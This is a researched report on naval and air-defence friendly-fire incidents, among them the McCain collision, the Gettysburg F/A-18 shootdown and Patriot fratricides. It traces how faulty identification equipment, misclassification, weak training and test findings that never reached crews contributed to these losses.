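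Two further problems turned the ship towards the tanker. The port and starboard throttles did not match, so the propellers pushed unevenly. Sailors in after steering, a compartment at the stern with its own controls, then briefly turned the rudder to port. The ships collided at 5:24 a.m.

In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB concluded that the touchscreen design made the operators' errors more likely. It separately found that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, and that the training was inadequate because it did not make sure watchstanders could perform basic functions such as this transfer. The Navy's own investigation added that several of the sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with different steering controls.

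So the crew had neither a written procedure nor reliable training for the step that went wrong. This lack matters more than the touchscreens alone, although Riviera's headline calls the screens the cause. The NTSB titled its own announcement *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. Its recommendations included training in transferring steering and thrust between all the bridge stations, and minimum rest standards for crews.

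The system had been in use for years without a major accident, although gCaptain reports that sailors understood it poorly and found ways to make do. Such a record can hide a gap in training, because crews may not need the missing knowledge until several things go wrong at once. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* also criticises the decision to move thrust control in a congested waterway. A crew that understood the risk would have had reason to postpone the move.

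The Navy announced in August 2019 that it would replace the touchscreen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting the following summer. Physical throttles remove some of the ways to make this error, but until the Navy refitted each ship, its crew still depended on procedures and training.

### USS Gettysburg: the faults before the shot

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, local time. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy published a redacted 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025.

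Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's defence against aircraft and missiles. It had three ways to learn that an aircraft was friendly without anyone speaking on the radio:

- IFF Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4.
- Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft share tracks and each aircraft reports its own position and identity.
- Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.

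*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's reconstruction based on the redacted report, states that all three had known faults when the ship deployed. Business Insider also reports that the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system early in the deployment, with problems in tracking, identification and weapons coordination.

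The IFF faults were frequent but intermittent. The watch officer's log for the week before the shootdown recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 malfunctions a day. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes watchstanders describing out-of-date IFF returns, Mode 5 replies that did not appear on the display, and replies that the system did not match to the shared tracks. In the last five hours the IFF failed five times. The crew reset it each time and did not report the failures to the carrier group.

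This broke the group commander's standing orders, which required every US ship to have fully working IFF. Shukla also quotes the Navy's definition of an equipment casualty, which depends on whether the crew can correct the fault within 48 hours. That may help explain the lack of reports, since a fault that disappears after a reset might not seem to qualify, however often it returns. But the definition is a poor guide to danger in air defence, where even a two-minute fault can be dangerous.

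### USS Gettysburg: minute by minute

The strike on 21 December was the Truman group's first against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking ships. The times below come from Shukla's chronology and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and are given in GMT, three hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:49 | Fighters launch to defend the carrier group. |
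| 17:11 | An E-2D radar aircraft launches and starts the shared radar network. |
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16. The outage lasts about three hours. |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft launch. |
| 18:21 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away. |
| 20:03 | The strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons. The E-2D tracks eight more threats, and some of the returning jets become extra defenders or tankers. |
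| 21:09 | Two ships each fire at an incoming missile. |
| By 21:51 | All the strike aircraft have landed. Some defending fighters, the tankers and the E-2D are still in the air. |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks. |
| 23:24 to 23:25 | Gettysburg announces that it is engaging and fires at the first track. |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires at the second. |

Several things had reduced what the crew could see shortly before 23:23. A helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, so the ship had limited the coverage of its main radar until just before the engagements. The E-2D was having trouble with its radar. The watch was changing in the combat information center while the jets returned. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

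Many of the crew also thought every friendly aircraft had landed. The captain, Justin Hodges, had been surprised to learn that strike jets were now defending the group and called his superiors to object. With no friendly aircraft expected and missiles arriving all evening, an unknown track heading for the ships looked like another missile.

The lead jet was in fact preparing to land. It was flying at 300 knots, had descended to about 2,000 feet and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was chasing a drone. The missile then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

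The crew of the other jet, about 5 nautical miles behind, saw the explosion and then the second launch. They tried to outrun the missile on afterburner and nearly ejected, but its motor burned out and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Accounts differ on how the engagement ended. The crew saw the missile explode in the water, The Washington Times reports that it deactivated before impact, and The Durango Herald reports that the ship stopped it. If the ship did stop it, someone aboard had recognised the mistake within seconds. Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

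By then there were warnings elsewhere. At 23:25 the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the display had labelled a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the investigation. The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so people without the authority to order a ceasefire may have tried to stop the shooting.

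The group used "command by negation", under which subordinate commanders act unless a superior overrules them. The superior was in much the same position as an operator supervising an automatic weapon, because a shot would go ahead unless he stopped it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second launch. He had about 40 seconds after the first launch to do so, while his staff were still working out what had happened.

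### What knowing about the IFF fault would have changed

A missing IFF reply means much less when the equipment is unreliable. Its weight as evidence is a ratio:

weight of no reply = chance that a missile gives no reply ÷ chance that a friendly jet gives no reply

As an illustration, suppose that working IFF shows a reply from 99 in 100 friendly jets, and that a missile never replies. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly jet to show no reply (1 ÷ 0.01). If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, that ratio falls to about 2 (1 ÷ 0.5). Now suppose that, before the IFF check, a track is ten times as likely to be a friendly jet as a missile. If no reply appears, the track is ten times as likely to be a missile as a jet when IFF is working, but about five times as likely to be a jet when IFF has the fault. An operator who does not know about the fault can therefore reason sensibly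 and still wrongly conclude that the track is probably a missile.

Several watchstanders told investigators that the IFF often failed. That knowledge was of limited use unless someone told the crew when the system was failing, and the new watch apparently did not know its condition that night. The investigation described the crew's assumption that Link 16 and IFF were working as "expectation and false belief," according to Marine Corps Times.

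Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a naval commentary, points out that Gettysburg's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 IFF challenge before a launch and will not fire at a target that answers correctly. The F/A-18s had Mode 5, so this last check should have protected them. The symptoms that watchstanders described suggest that valid replies could have been lost or attached to the wrong track, but they do not establish what happened to that final challenge.

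### Equipment, communication and joint training

The investigation criticised all three, and they need different remedies.

One passage of the report lists the deficient condition of the ship's IFF and data-sharing systems among the circumstances that made the decision to fire imprudent. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failures contributed, but this cannot be right as it stands, because the article also describes the IFF malfunction and its effect on the crew's screens. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers. The Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults after the incident.

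Word of the latest IFF failures reached neither the carrier group nor the incoming watch. The group therefore could not tighten its procedures, and the watch could not discount the missing replies. Neither step required new software. A warning at the change of watch would have taken seconds, although nobody can be sure that the captain would have acted on it under that pressure.

The ships had trained together little in the months before the shootdown. Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. The Navy had also cut a ten-day group exercise to two days because there were too few tankers to refuel the ships. A group official told investigators that there had been no time to learn from what went wrong before moving to the next item on the list.

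The cruiser Gettysburg controlled the group's missiles and a commander on the carrier controlled the fighters, so each needed to know what the other was doing. But the cruiser took no part in planning the strike. According to Shukla, its crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones in which ships and fighters could both engage. Many of the crew did not know when the aircraft would return. Better coordination could have saved the jets even with faulty IFF, though perfect IFF might also have saved them.

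U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up firmly when a superior seems to be making a mistake) on the cruiser. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults. The Army's 2004 statement on Patriot had the opposite gap, leaving out the shortcomings in training. A crew that read only the public summary in either case would have missed part of the problem.

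The investigation placed most of the responsibility on Hodges, whose decision it called "neither reasonable nor prudent". It found that he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch. It also found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. That finding may partly reflect hindsight, because Gettysburg fired within about two minutes of detecting the tracks, and the information was spread across several ships and aircraft whose data links worked badly.

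Automation has a limited place in these findings. People identified the tracks as missiles, and the captain, not Aegis, decided to engage them. But the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. That reliance was unwarranted because the equipment had been failing all week.

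Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised the Navy to send the report to dozens of units and commands so that they could change their practices. The Navy started 15 training initiatives. One pilot's description of the shootdown appeared on social media months before the report came out, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its limited proficiency. He wrote that an accurate assessment would have encouraged people to question more.

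### The four fighters lost in 2026

Friendly fire has reportedly brought down four American fighters in the war with Iran. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three F-15Es in March, during the first days of the war, according to the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). This account does not identify which system they used, whether it was in an automatic mode or why they mistook the jets for a threat. Those details are needed to judge whether the losses resemble the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

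The fourth aircraft, an Air Force F-16, went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December. The pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. Two days later Central Command said in a preliminary explanation that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, describe this as the American military's first public explanation.

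An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the F-16. Iranian officials had already said that another US aircraft hit it. Slayton reports that it was still unclear whether a weapon struck the jet directly. Central Command did not name the type of aircraft that fired.

The F-16 loss followed several Iranian drone and missile launches against merchant ships and American forces. Gettysburg's crew had also fired after hours of real attacks, but this similarity does not establish a common cause. Central Command has not publicly blamed an automated system, a known fault or a gap in training. The early explanation of the Vincennes shootdown was wrong about the airliner's speed, height and route, which is a good reason to wait for the full investigation.

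The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced on 6 December that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for attacks on American or allied forces by their own side. Anyone comparing these losses with earlier ones will need to search for both terms.

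## What tests and exercises had already shown

Patriot crews had been "shooting down" friendly aircraft in exercises for fifteen years before they did so for real in Iraq. Three different faults could lead a battery to fire on a friendly jet. The jet's IFF reply might not get through, the computer might classify the jet as a missile, or the radar might produce a false track and the interceptor might then home in on a real jet nearby. Whether anyone could have warned the crews of 2003 depends on which of these faults the exercises revealed.

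### Simulated shootdowns, 1988 to 2002

Before Patriot entered service, a panel of the Army Science Board (1981) studied how the Army tested electronic systems and heard from Patriot's project manager. It found little evidence of a coherent plan for testing whether different systems could operate side by side, though it acknowledged that it might not have seen all the planning. It also warned that interference among systems could be a major factor in battle. After the 2003 war, John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org told MIT Technology Review that the Army had failed to anticipate how neighbouring Patriot batteries could confuse one another.

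Before Patriot arrived, American forces kept fighters and surface-to-air missiles apart by giving each its own zone. Patriot's range reached into the fighters' zones. Green Flag, a US Air Force exercise, showed the consequences in 1988. UPI (2003) gives the results from a master's thesis by Jeffrey Chlebowski, a retired Marine major. With IFF and radio jammed, Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly fighters that strayed into missile zones 50% of the time. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6%:

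share of mistaken shots that IFF prevented = 1 − (6 ÷ 50) = 88%

Friendly pilots therefore depended heavily on IFF, and some came under simulated fire even when it worked. The 6% covers only jets that had already strayed into a missile zone, so it is not comparable with the 2003 rate of about 1 in 20,500 sorties.

Grosvenor (1991), an Air Force major, adds in *Joint Engagement Zone (JEZ)* that Green Flag exercises in 1988 and 1989 showed more fratricide and more missiles used when ground batteries and fighters shared airspace. Grosvenor was studying a proposed remedy in which both would operate in one zone and fire only at aircraft they had positively identified as hostile, using new technology that could recognise an aircraft without any reply from it. The Pentagon ordered a joint test of the idea. A trial in August 1993, probably part of that test, put Patriot and other air defences in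 airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. According to UPI, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, called the results "disturbing" in 1996 and said simulated fratricide was unacceptably high.

A Pentagon report of the same year used similar language. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quotes it as finding "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s. The two documents may describe some of the same trials, so they should not count as separate discoveries. The quotation does not include a rate or identify the fault that caused the mistaken shots.

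In the 1991 Gulf War, between these trials, Patriot crews did not fire on any allied aircraft. They were under "weapons hold", the strictest setting. UPI presents Green Flag as a reason for that caution. If UPI is right, commanders had already used an exercise finding to change how crews operated, without new equipment. Riggs reports that in 2003, by contrast, batteries were on "weapons free", and that he saw no change in the rules of engagement after weeks of false tracks.

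A simulation presented at a testing workshop in 1995 produced another procedural remedy, meant to protect friendly aircraft if IFF failed. Within Patriot's range, friendly aircraft strayed from the expected flight paths for 30 to 79 seconds, while every hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. Waiting 60 seconds before firing would have cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86% without letting more enemies through, UPI reports. If the friendly aircraft's strays had been spread evenly between 30 and 79 seconds, only about 61% (30 ÷ 49) would have ended within 60 seconds, so most must have been short.

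Crews could have adopted that rule without waiting for new software, but it suited only tracks that the computer had classified as aircraft, because a crew cannot wait a minute before responding to an incoming missile. The computers had classified both aircraft lost in 2003 as missiles, and the RAF board estimated that the Patriot crew had only about a minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado.

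Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still happening less than a year before the invasion. CBS News reports that the military confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a Patriot firing real missiles would have "shot down an entire four-ship formation of F-16's". Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a spokesperson for US Joint Forces Command, which oversaw joint training, who confirmed that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" in a field evaluation in March 2000. There were further simulated engagements of friendly forces in April 2002.

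The Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team, which studied how the services told friend from enemy, probably ran the 2000 evaluation. Budget papers from the U.S. Navy (2003) describe annual field evaluations that included identification of aircraft by ground and naval air defences. Small and Gresback's *Team evaluates combat identification* describes a later exercise with nearly 2,000 participants. Analysts recorded almost every part of it, looked for the causes of conflicting data and sent their recommendations to senior military leaders. In October 2003 the team also briefed the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group that was reviewing Patriot. However, neither account describes a way for the team's findings to reach Patriot crews.

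The public accounts don't give the number of friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot safely in 1997, 2000 or 2002, so the exercises show that mistaken engagements kept happening, but not how often. The accounts also don't explain whether the computers had misclassified the jets or had failed to identify them as friendly. A crew that heard only about "friendly fire in exercises" might have become more careful with unknown aircraft but still trusted a symbol that marked a target as a missile.

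### Friendly aircraft that did not answer

The evidence is clearer on identification friend or foe (IFF). The Defense Science Board wrote that the poor performance of Mode 4 in Iraq was "not exactly a surprise", because it had appeared in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that there had never been enough support for a lasting fix.

A briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre after the invasion, quoted by Government Executive, reached a similar conclusion about earlier exercises and tests in Southwest Asia, the military's term for the region that includes Iraq and Kuwait. The share of aircraft that crews could positively identify there "remains too low", with "too many points of failure". One cause was the number of radars sending IFF challenges, which overloaded the aircraft's transponders. This problem would tend to get worse as more units arrived.

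In an official report in 1995, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's director of operational testing from 1994 to 2001, had also identified as a weakness the services' use of different message formats, standards and terminology, and different methods for deciding whether two radars were following the same aircraft. A battery might therefore not benefit from an identification that another unit had already made. Coyle told Government Executive that fixing such problems "clearly was not a priority" in the equipment's development.

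By 2003, the Army and the Pentagon had ample evidence that a missing IFF reply was only a weak sign of an enemy. This was useful for crews to know because Patriot's computer counted a missing reply as one sign of an anti-radiation missile.

### Twenty years of human-factors assessments

Misclassification is harder to trace in public records. The main source is Hawley's 2007 review. It began when the training command's manager for Patriot asked, during the 2006 software test, how two decades of MANPRINT work had missed the problems Hawley's team was reporting.

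Hawley and his colleagues reviewed the available MANPRINT assessments and test reports on Patriot from the mid-1980s into the 1990s. Much of the early work dealt with what he called "1472 issues", after the military's design standard for human engineering. Specialists checked whether controls and displays had suitable features and whether operators could understand the symbols on the screen. They also relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with experienced users.

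Such checks can find a badly placed switch or a confusing symbol, but they cannot show whether an operator will notice that a clearly drawn missile symbol stands for a friendly jet. As engineers automated more of Patriot, the operators' work shifted towards supervising the computer, but the specialists kept assessing the system much as they had before. Hawley found no discussion in the documents of whether operators could still supervise the system effectively, or of the greater expertise they would need.

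The assessments also did not mention well-known accidents elsewhere. By the end of the 1980s, specialists could have drawn on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Vincennes shootdown, which had both prompted wide discussion of how people supervise complex systems.

Hawley reports that many of the human-performance problems of 2003 had begun to show up in earlier tests, but the MANPRINT specialists raised no alarm. Each problem was usually treated as an isolated training issue that a school or unit could fix later, and most of those fixes never happened.

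His central finding is that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, that software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and that information about it did not reach operator training, battle command practices, tactics or units' written procedures. Crews needed this information to doubt a missile symbol, and they had no obvious place to learn it.

Hawley was criticising his own profession, including the laboratory he worked for, which makes the admission more credible. But the review does not list the assessments, count how many mentioned each problem, or give misclassification rates. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests had shown a jet being mistaken for a ballistic missile, as in the F/A-18 case, or only other kinds of confusion. Hawley had also reached much of his diagnosis in 2004, before he reviewed the archive.

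He had warned of these errors in a paper in 1992, the year after Patriot's first war. His 2007 review does not cite that paper, so the review does not show whether the people who designed the tests or wrote the courses had read it. Nor is the 1992 paper evidence that crews heard the warning.

### The safeguard that nobody tested

The Army had a reason to believe it could live with misclassification. According to Hawley, it assumed that operators would compensate for the computer's known errors, but no test ever checked this. The assumption matters because the risk depends on the computer and the crew together:

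chance of firing on a jet = chance that the computer misclassifies it × chance that the crew misses the error

Suppose Patriot's computer misclassifies one friendly jet in 1,000. If crews catch nine in ten of these errors, they will fire on one friendly jet in 10,000. If they catch only one in ten, they will fire on about one in 1,100, which is nine times the risk with the same equipment. Patriot's tests produced evidence on the computer's errors, but how often crews would catch them was still a guess.

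To measure how well crews caught misclassifications, testers would have had to show them a mix of real missiles and jets misclassified as missiles, under realistic time pressure, and count how many jets they spared. Testers would also have had to count the real missiles that crews let through, because a crew could spare every jet by never firing.

Such a test needs properly trained soldiers. After reviewing a sample of operational tests, Hawley and a colleague had warned in 1990 that poorly prepared soldiers were among the most common reasons tests failed. If unprepared crews miss the errors, nobody can tell whether the task is too hard or the crews needed more training.

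In 2003, Alpha Battery held its fire on the second F/A-18 after its officers examined the flight data, so a crew could sometimes compensate when it had time. The loss of the Tornado and White's F/A-18 showed that nobody could rely on crews to do so.

### What the crews knew

Coyle and Hawley seem to disagree about whether the people operating Patriot had been told about its problems identifying aircraft. CBS News asked Coyle whether "the people who ran the Patriot system" would have been aware of these problems. "They certainly should have been," he replied. "I believe they were." Hawley wrote that users were not informed about misclassification or, if they were, that "little effective responsive action was taken".

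Coyle may have been talking about programme officials and commanders rather than crews. He went on to explain that preventing friendly fire had received less money and priority than hitting targets, and officials and commanders make those decisions. He knew that side of the work well, having overseen the tests for seven years. His statement is good evidence that officials knew of the danger, but he offered it as a belief and did not describe any warning that reached a crew.

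The test record supports what he said about priorities, since poor results gave the programme an urgent reason to concentrate on hitting missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the PAC-3, Patriot's newest interceptor, had only four operational tests before the war. Of the seven PAC-3s involved, two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch.

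Even Coyle may not have known the full extent of the classification problem. He told Boese in April 2003 that the radar should be able to distinguish an aircraft from a missile, but it was unclear whether the software used the radar's information properly. He may have been avoiding discussion of classified results, or he may have known about mistaken engagements in exercises without knowing their cause.

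Hawley's account does not make clear how widely the problem was known. He counted training developers and operational units among Patriot's users, and wrote that users had gone along with the system's developers in treating classification accuracy as not urgent. Some users must therefore have known about the problem. But he also wrote that users still believed the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Probably a few officers in schools and headquarters knew about the fault, while most operators did not.

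A Patriot battery in Jordan encountered false tracks in the months before the invasion, according to an internal Army briefing that Riggs describes. Nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Sharing the information across the region could have minimised the problem, according to the briefing. Soldiers and commanders in Riggs's battalion told him they had never seen anything like these tracks before they arrived in Kuwait. An officer in the battalion then wrote daily reports about them for higher headquarters.

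Brigadier General Howard Bromberg, who commanded the Army's air and missile defence forces in the region, nevertheless told Riggs shortly before the war that he was comfortable with Patriot's capability. He had been involved in testing and cited the system's "numerous test shots". Successful shots showed that Patriot could hit a target, but did not show whether it would select the correct one.

Hawley's finding on misclassification deserves more weight than Coyle's belief. Hawley examined the training and procedures through which a warning would have reached operators and found no warning in them. Some crews may still have heard about the problem informally, especially those who had taken part in the exercises, but they would not necessarily have known which flight paths caused misclassification or what to check before firing.

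### Test reports after 2003

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) was still reporting problems with operators' preparation long after the shootdowns. DOT&E's findings on three successive software upgrades are in its account of the 2006 test, its *Patriot/MEADS* for 2010, and its *Patriot* for 2013.

| Upgrade | Operational test | Finding about crews |
|---|---|---|
| Post-Deployment Build 6 | 2006 | Some operations needed more expertise than the Army's training standard required |
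| Build 6.5 | November 2009 to July 2010 | Complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training" |
| Build 7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements" |

The soldiers in the Build 7 test may have been less skilled than usual because the Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy. That cannot explain the whole pattern, since DOT&E had also found training inadequate in both earlier tests.

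The reports also show that testers still could not fully reproduce the conditions of 2003. DOT&E's *Patriot* for 2012 repeated a recommendation that the Army upgrade its test simulators to model IFF. Without IFF, the simulators could not show how a crew would handle a friendly jet that failed to reply, as the Tornado had. A year later, DOT&E judged that the Army had dealt with 14 of 21 recommendations, and this one was no longer listed as open.

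Two other recommendations remained open. DOT&E wanted the Army to fire Patriot at a target imitating an anti-radiation missile, to check its models of such an engagement. Ten years after a crew shot down the Tornado, believing it was one of these missiles, the Army had not held that test. DOT&E also wanted Patriot to take part in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, like those in which the simulated shootdowns had occurred before the war. DOT&E repeated both requests in a later report and again asked for training that would prepare operators for combat.

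In 2013, DOT&E also found that the Army had not examined the procedures crews had learned thoroughly enough before the Build 7 test, and that these procedures made Patriot perform worse against some threats. More practice of the same procedures would not have helped.

The public reports do not identify those threats. The details are in a classified assessment from April 2013. DOT&E was still citing that assessment in 2016, when it warned that any faults the Army had not corrected could carry over into the next upgrade, Build 8.

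## Why test findings stop short of the crews

Testers reported that Patriot operators were poorly prepared after three successive software upgrades, but a test report cannot change a training course by itself. Under the US Army's rules in 2006, the office responsible for faulty equipment had to produce a plan to correct it, while the commands responsible for inadequate training did not have to reply to the testers' findings.

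### Two findings from one test

The Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software exposed problems with both equipment and training. The system dropped some tracks and wrongly matched others. The Army Evaluation Center also concluded that the software required more of operators than the Army's training standard did. Hawley, whose team assessed human performance in the test, describes how the Army handled the two kinds of problem differently.

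| | Fault in the equipment | Gap in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who could fix it | Programme office, through the contractor | Training command for courses; Forces Command and other major commands for training in units |
| Required reply | A "get-well plan" | None |
| Deadline | A target date for each fault | None |
| Who had to follow it up | The Army's independent evaluator | Nobody |

Under the U.S. Army's *Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2004), the regulation then in force (AR 700-142), equipment that met every requirement received a full release. Equipment that fell short could still go to units under a conditional release, which limited its quantity, location and use. A general in the command receiving the equipment had to accept the conditions in writing. A get-well plan, meant to achieve full release within three years, had to list each shortcoming, the reason for it, an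 interim solution and a target date.

Crews need the interim solution most. If a software correction is a year away, operators need to know now that the computer may drop a track, and what to do when it does. The general's signature showed that the command knew about the problem, but the operators may still not have known.

The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the training command or Forces Command. It could tell them about a training problem, but they did not have to acknowledge it or say what they would do. According to Hawley, apparently only the Army's operations staff could order them to act.

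The regulation also required the training command to supply a statement before a release verifying that training in Army schools was adequate. The evaluator had to state its position on the release. If it objected and lower commanders could not settle the matter, the head of Army Materiel Command decided. The evaluator could not order a new course, but it could therefore have opposed the release until someone dealt with the training.

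These powers were weak in practice. The training command's statement covered schools rather than practice in units, and the regulation did not tie it to test results. An objection from the evaluator would have held up the whole upgrade. Hawley reports that the request to release the 2006 software contained the usual assurances that all was well and mostly ignored the human-performance problems. Problems the request left out were unlikely to enter the get-well plan.

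It is also uncertain how closely anyone followed up on the get-well plans for equipment. Hawley names the evaluator as the monitor, but the U.S. Army regulation assigned the review of these plans to a logistics official in the Army secretariat. Both may have monitored the plans, since the evaluator received copies of the release documents.

### How the rules have changed

The gap had narrowed by January 2013, when the U.S. Army issued a new edition of the regulation. The training command still had to assess whether training was adequate, but a shortfall could now become a formal condition of release. If it did, the training command had to accept the plan for correcting it, and no one could close the condition without that command's agreement. The receiving command also had to accept the whole plan before the release.

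Many training problems would still have been hard to fit into this process. The 2013 edition defined a condition as something identifiable, correctable, measurable and tied to a stated requirement. A computer that drops too many tracks easily meets that definition, but a crew's excessive trust in the computer meets it only if the Army has said how many of the computer's errors a crew must catch. Patriot's testers had never measured how many errors crews caught.

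The rules also allowed the Army to stop trying to fix a fault. If attempts to correct it had failed and the official in charge of the release decided that nobody could eliminate it, the system could move to full release, provided it met safety requirements and someone had formally accepted the remaining risk. Safety would then depend on crews knowing about the fault, but the notice that the programme office had to give the commands using the system was about the change in the system's status.

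The stronger rules did not quickly solve Patriot's training problem, which DOT&E was still reporting after the new edition appeared.

The Army has since replaced this process. A policy announced in July 2026 gives the decision to release equipment to portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programmes. According to McCallum (2026), in *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*, each programme first assesses how much risk it can tolerate, based on how urgently soldiers need the equipment, how complex it is and how many units will receive it. The programme then chooses the relevant requirements from a library, instead of removing items from a fixed list as before. It also reaches an early agreement with specialists on what evidence they will need.

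A training finding therefore has a better chance of reaching crews than it had in 2006 if the programme chooses a training requirement and agrees how to test it, but it may again have no formal route if the programme leaves training out. McCallum, who leads the Army's work on materiel release, names safety, testing, sustainment, legal and policy staff among those who shaped the new process, but does not mention the organisations that train crews.

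A wider reorganisation might bring the two routes closer together. Brent Ingraham, the Army's acquisition chief, complained that accountability was "distributed across multiple organizations and functions", according to the U.S. Army's *The Army’s 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities*. Hawley had described much the same problem eighteen years earlier. The new portfolio executives report to Ingraham's office on acquisition and to the new Transformation and Training Command on requirements, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*. This gives the people who buy weapons a direct link to the command responsible for training, but the link covers what the Army needs from a weapon and does not put the executives in charge of the Army's schools.

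### Testing after the design is fixed

Even a finding that reaches the right office may arrive too late. Hawley compares the Pentagon's usual way of developing weapons to an "irreversible waterfall". Officials set detailed requirements, a contractor builds the system, and most of the serious evaluation comes just before a major decision on the programme, when the design is nearly complete. Programme offices answer mainly for schedule and spending, and they rarely have the time or money to revise the design.

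Late testing also shifts the burden from designers to crews. Designers can change a misleading display if they learn about the problem early, but if they learn at the end, operators have to work around it. The design flaw then becomes a training problem, and in 2006 nobody was required to respond to findings about training.

Poor test results sometimes lead to a system being abandoned, which can be extremely expensive, and few programme managers would want that outcome. The US Federal Aviation Administration had spent more than $3.5 billion on its Advanced Automation System for air traffic control when the project collapsed in the 1990s. Hawley attributes the collapse to controllers' reluctance to accept the system and to operational tests that suggested it might be unreliable.

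Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Hawley acknowledges that specialists in human performance give better advice once they have a prototype to examine. They can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make with an automated system, but not how many or when. Early trials with soldiers can therefore find problems that a review of the plans would miss.

The Army has adopted much of this argument. The U.S. Army's *AR 70 1 Adaptive Acquisition Framework 2023* (2024) tells programme managers to involve operational testers throughout development instead of relying on a final pass-or-fail test. Testing should give commanders "clear, relevant information about capabilities and limitations". Patriot crews needed similar information before 2003, but the instruction covers commanders and does not specify how operators will get the information.

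Soldiers are also handling some new equipment earlier. The Army's test command can issue a safety release, which allows soldiers to use equipment in an approved test or training programme before the Army has approved it for general issue. Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, reports that the command provided these releases faster for Project FlyTrap 4.5, an exercise in Germany in November 2025. An early trial can expose a fault while designers still have time to correct it, but it will reveal much less about crews if the soldiers have barely learned to use the equipment.

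Poor preparation can also spoil a formal test. Test planners sometimes restrict or script events to suit what an unprepared crew can do, and Hawley saw a great deal of this in 2006. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, calls the result a "hollow test" because it adds little knowledge about the system. A scripted test is particularly unlikely to show how a crew handles an unexpected false track.

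### Human performance as a secondary matter

Army testers classified soldiers' performance under supportability, the category for whether the Army can maintain and support a system in service. They did not treat it as part of the weapon's performance. Hawley believes this encouraged testers to concentrate on hardware and software and to rely on questionnaires to assess the operators.

The distinction makes little sense for an automated weapon, because both the crew and the computer affect whether a battery fires on a friendly jet.

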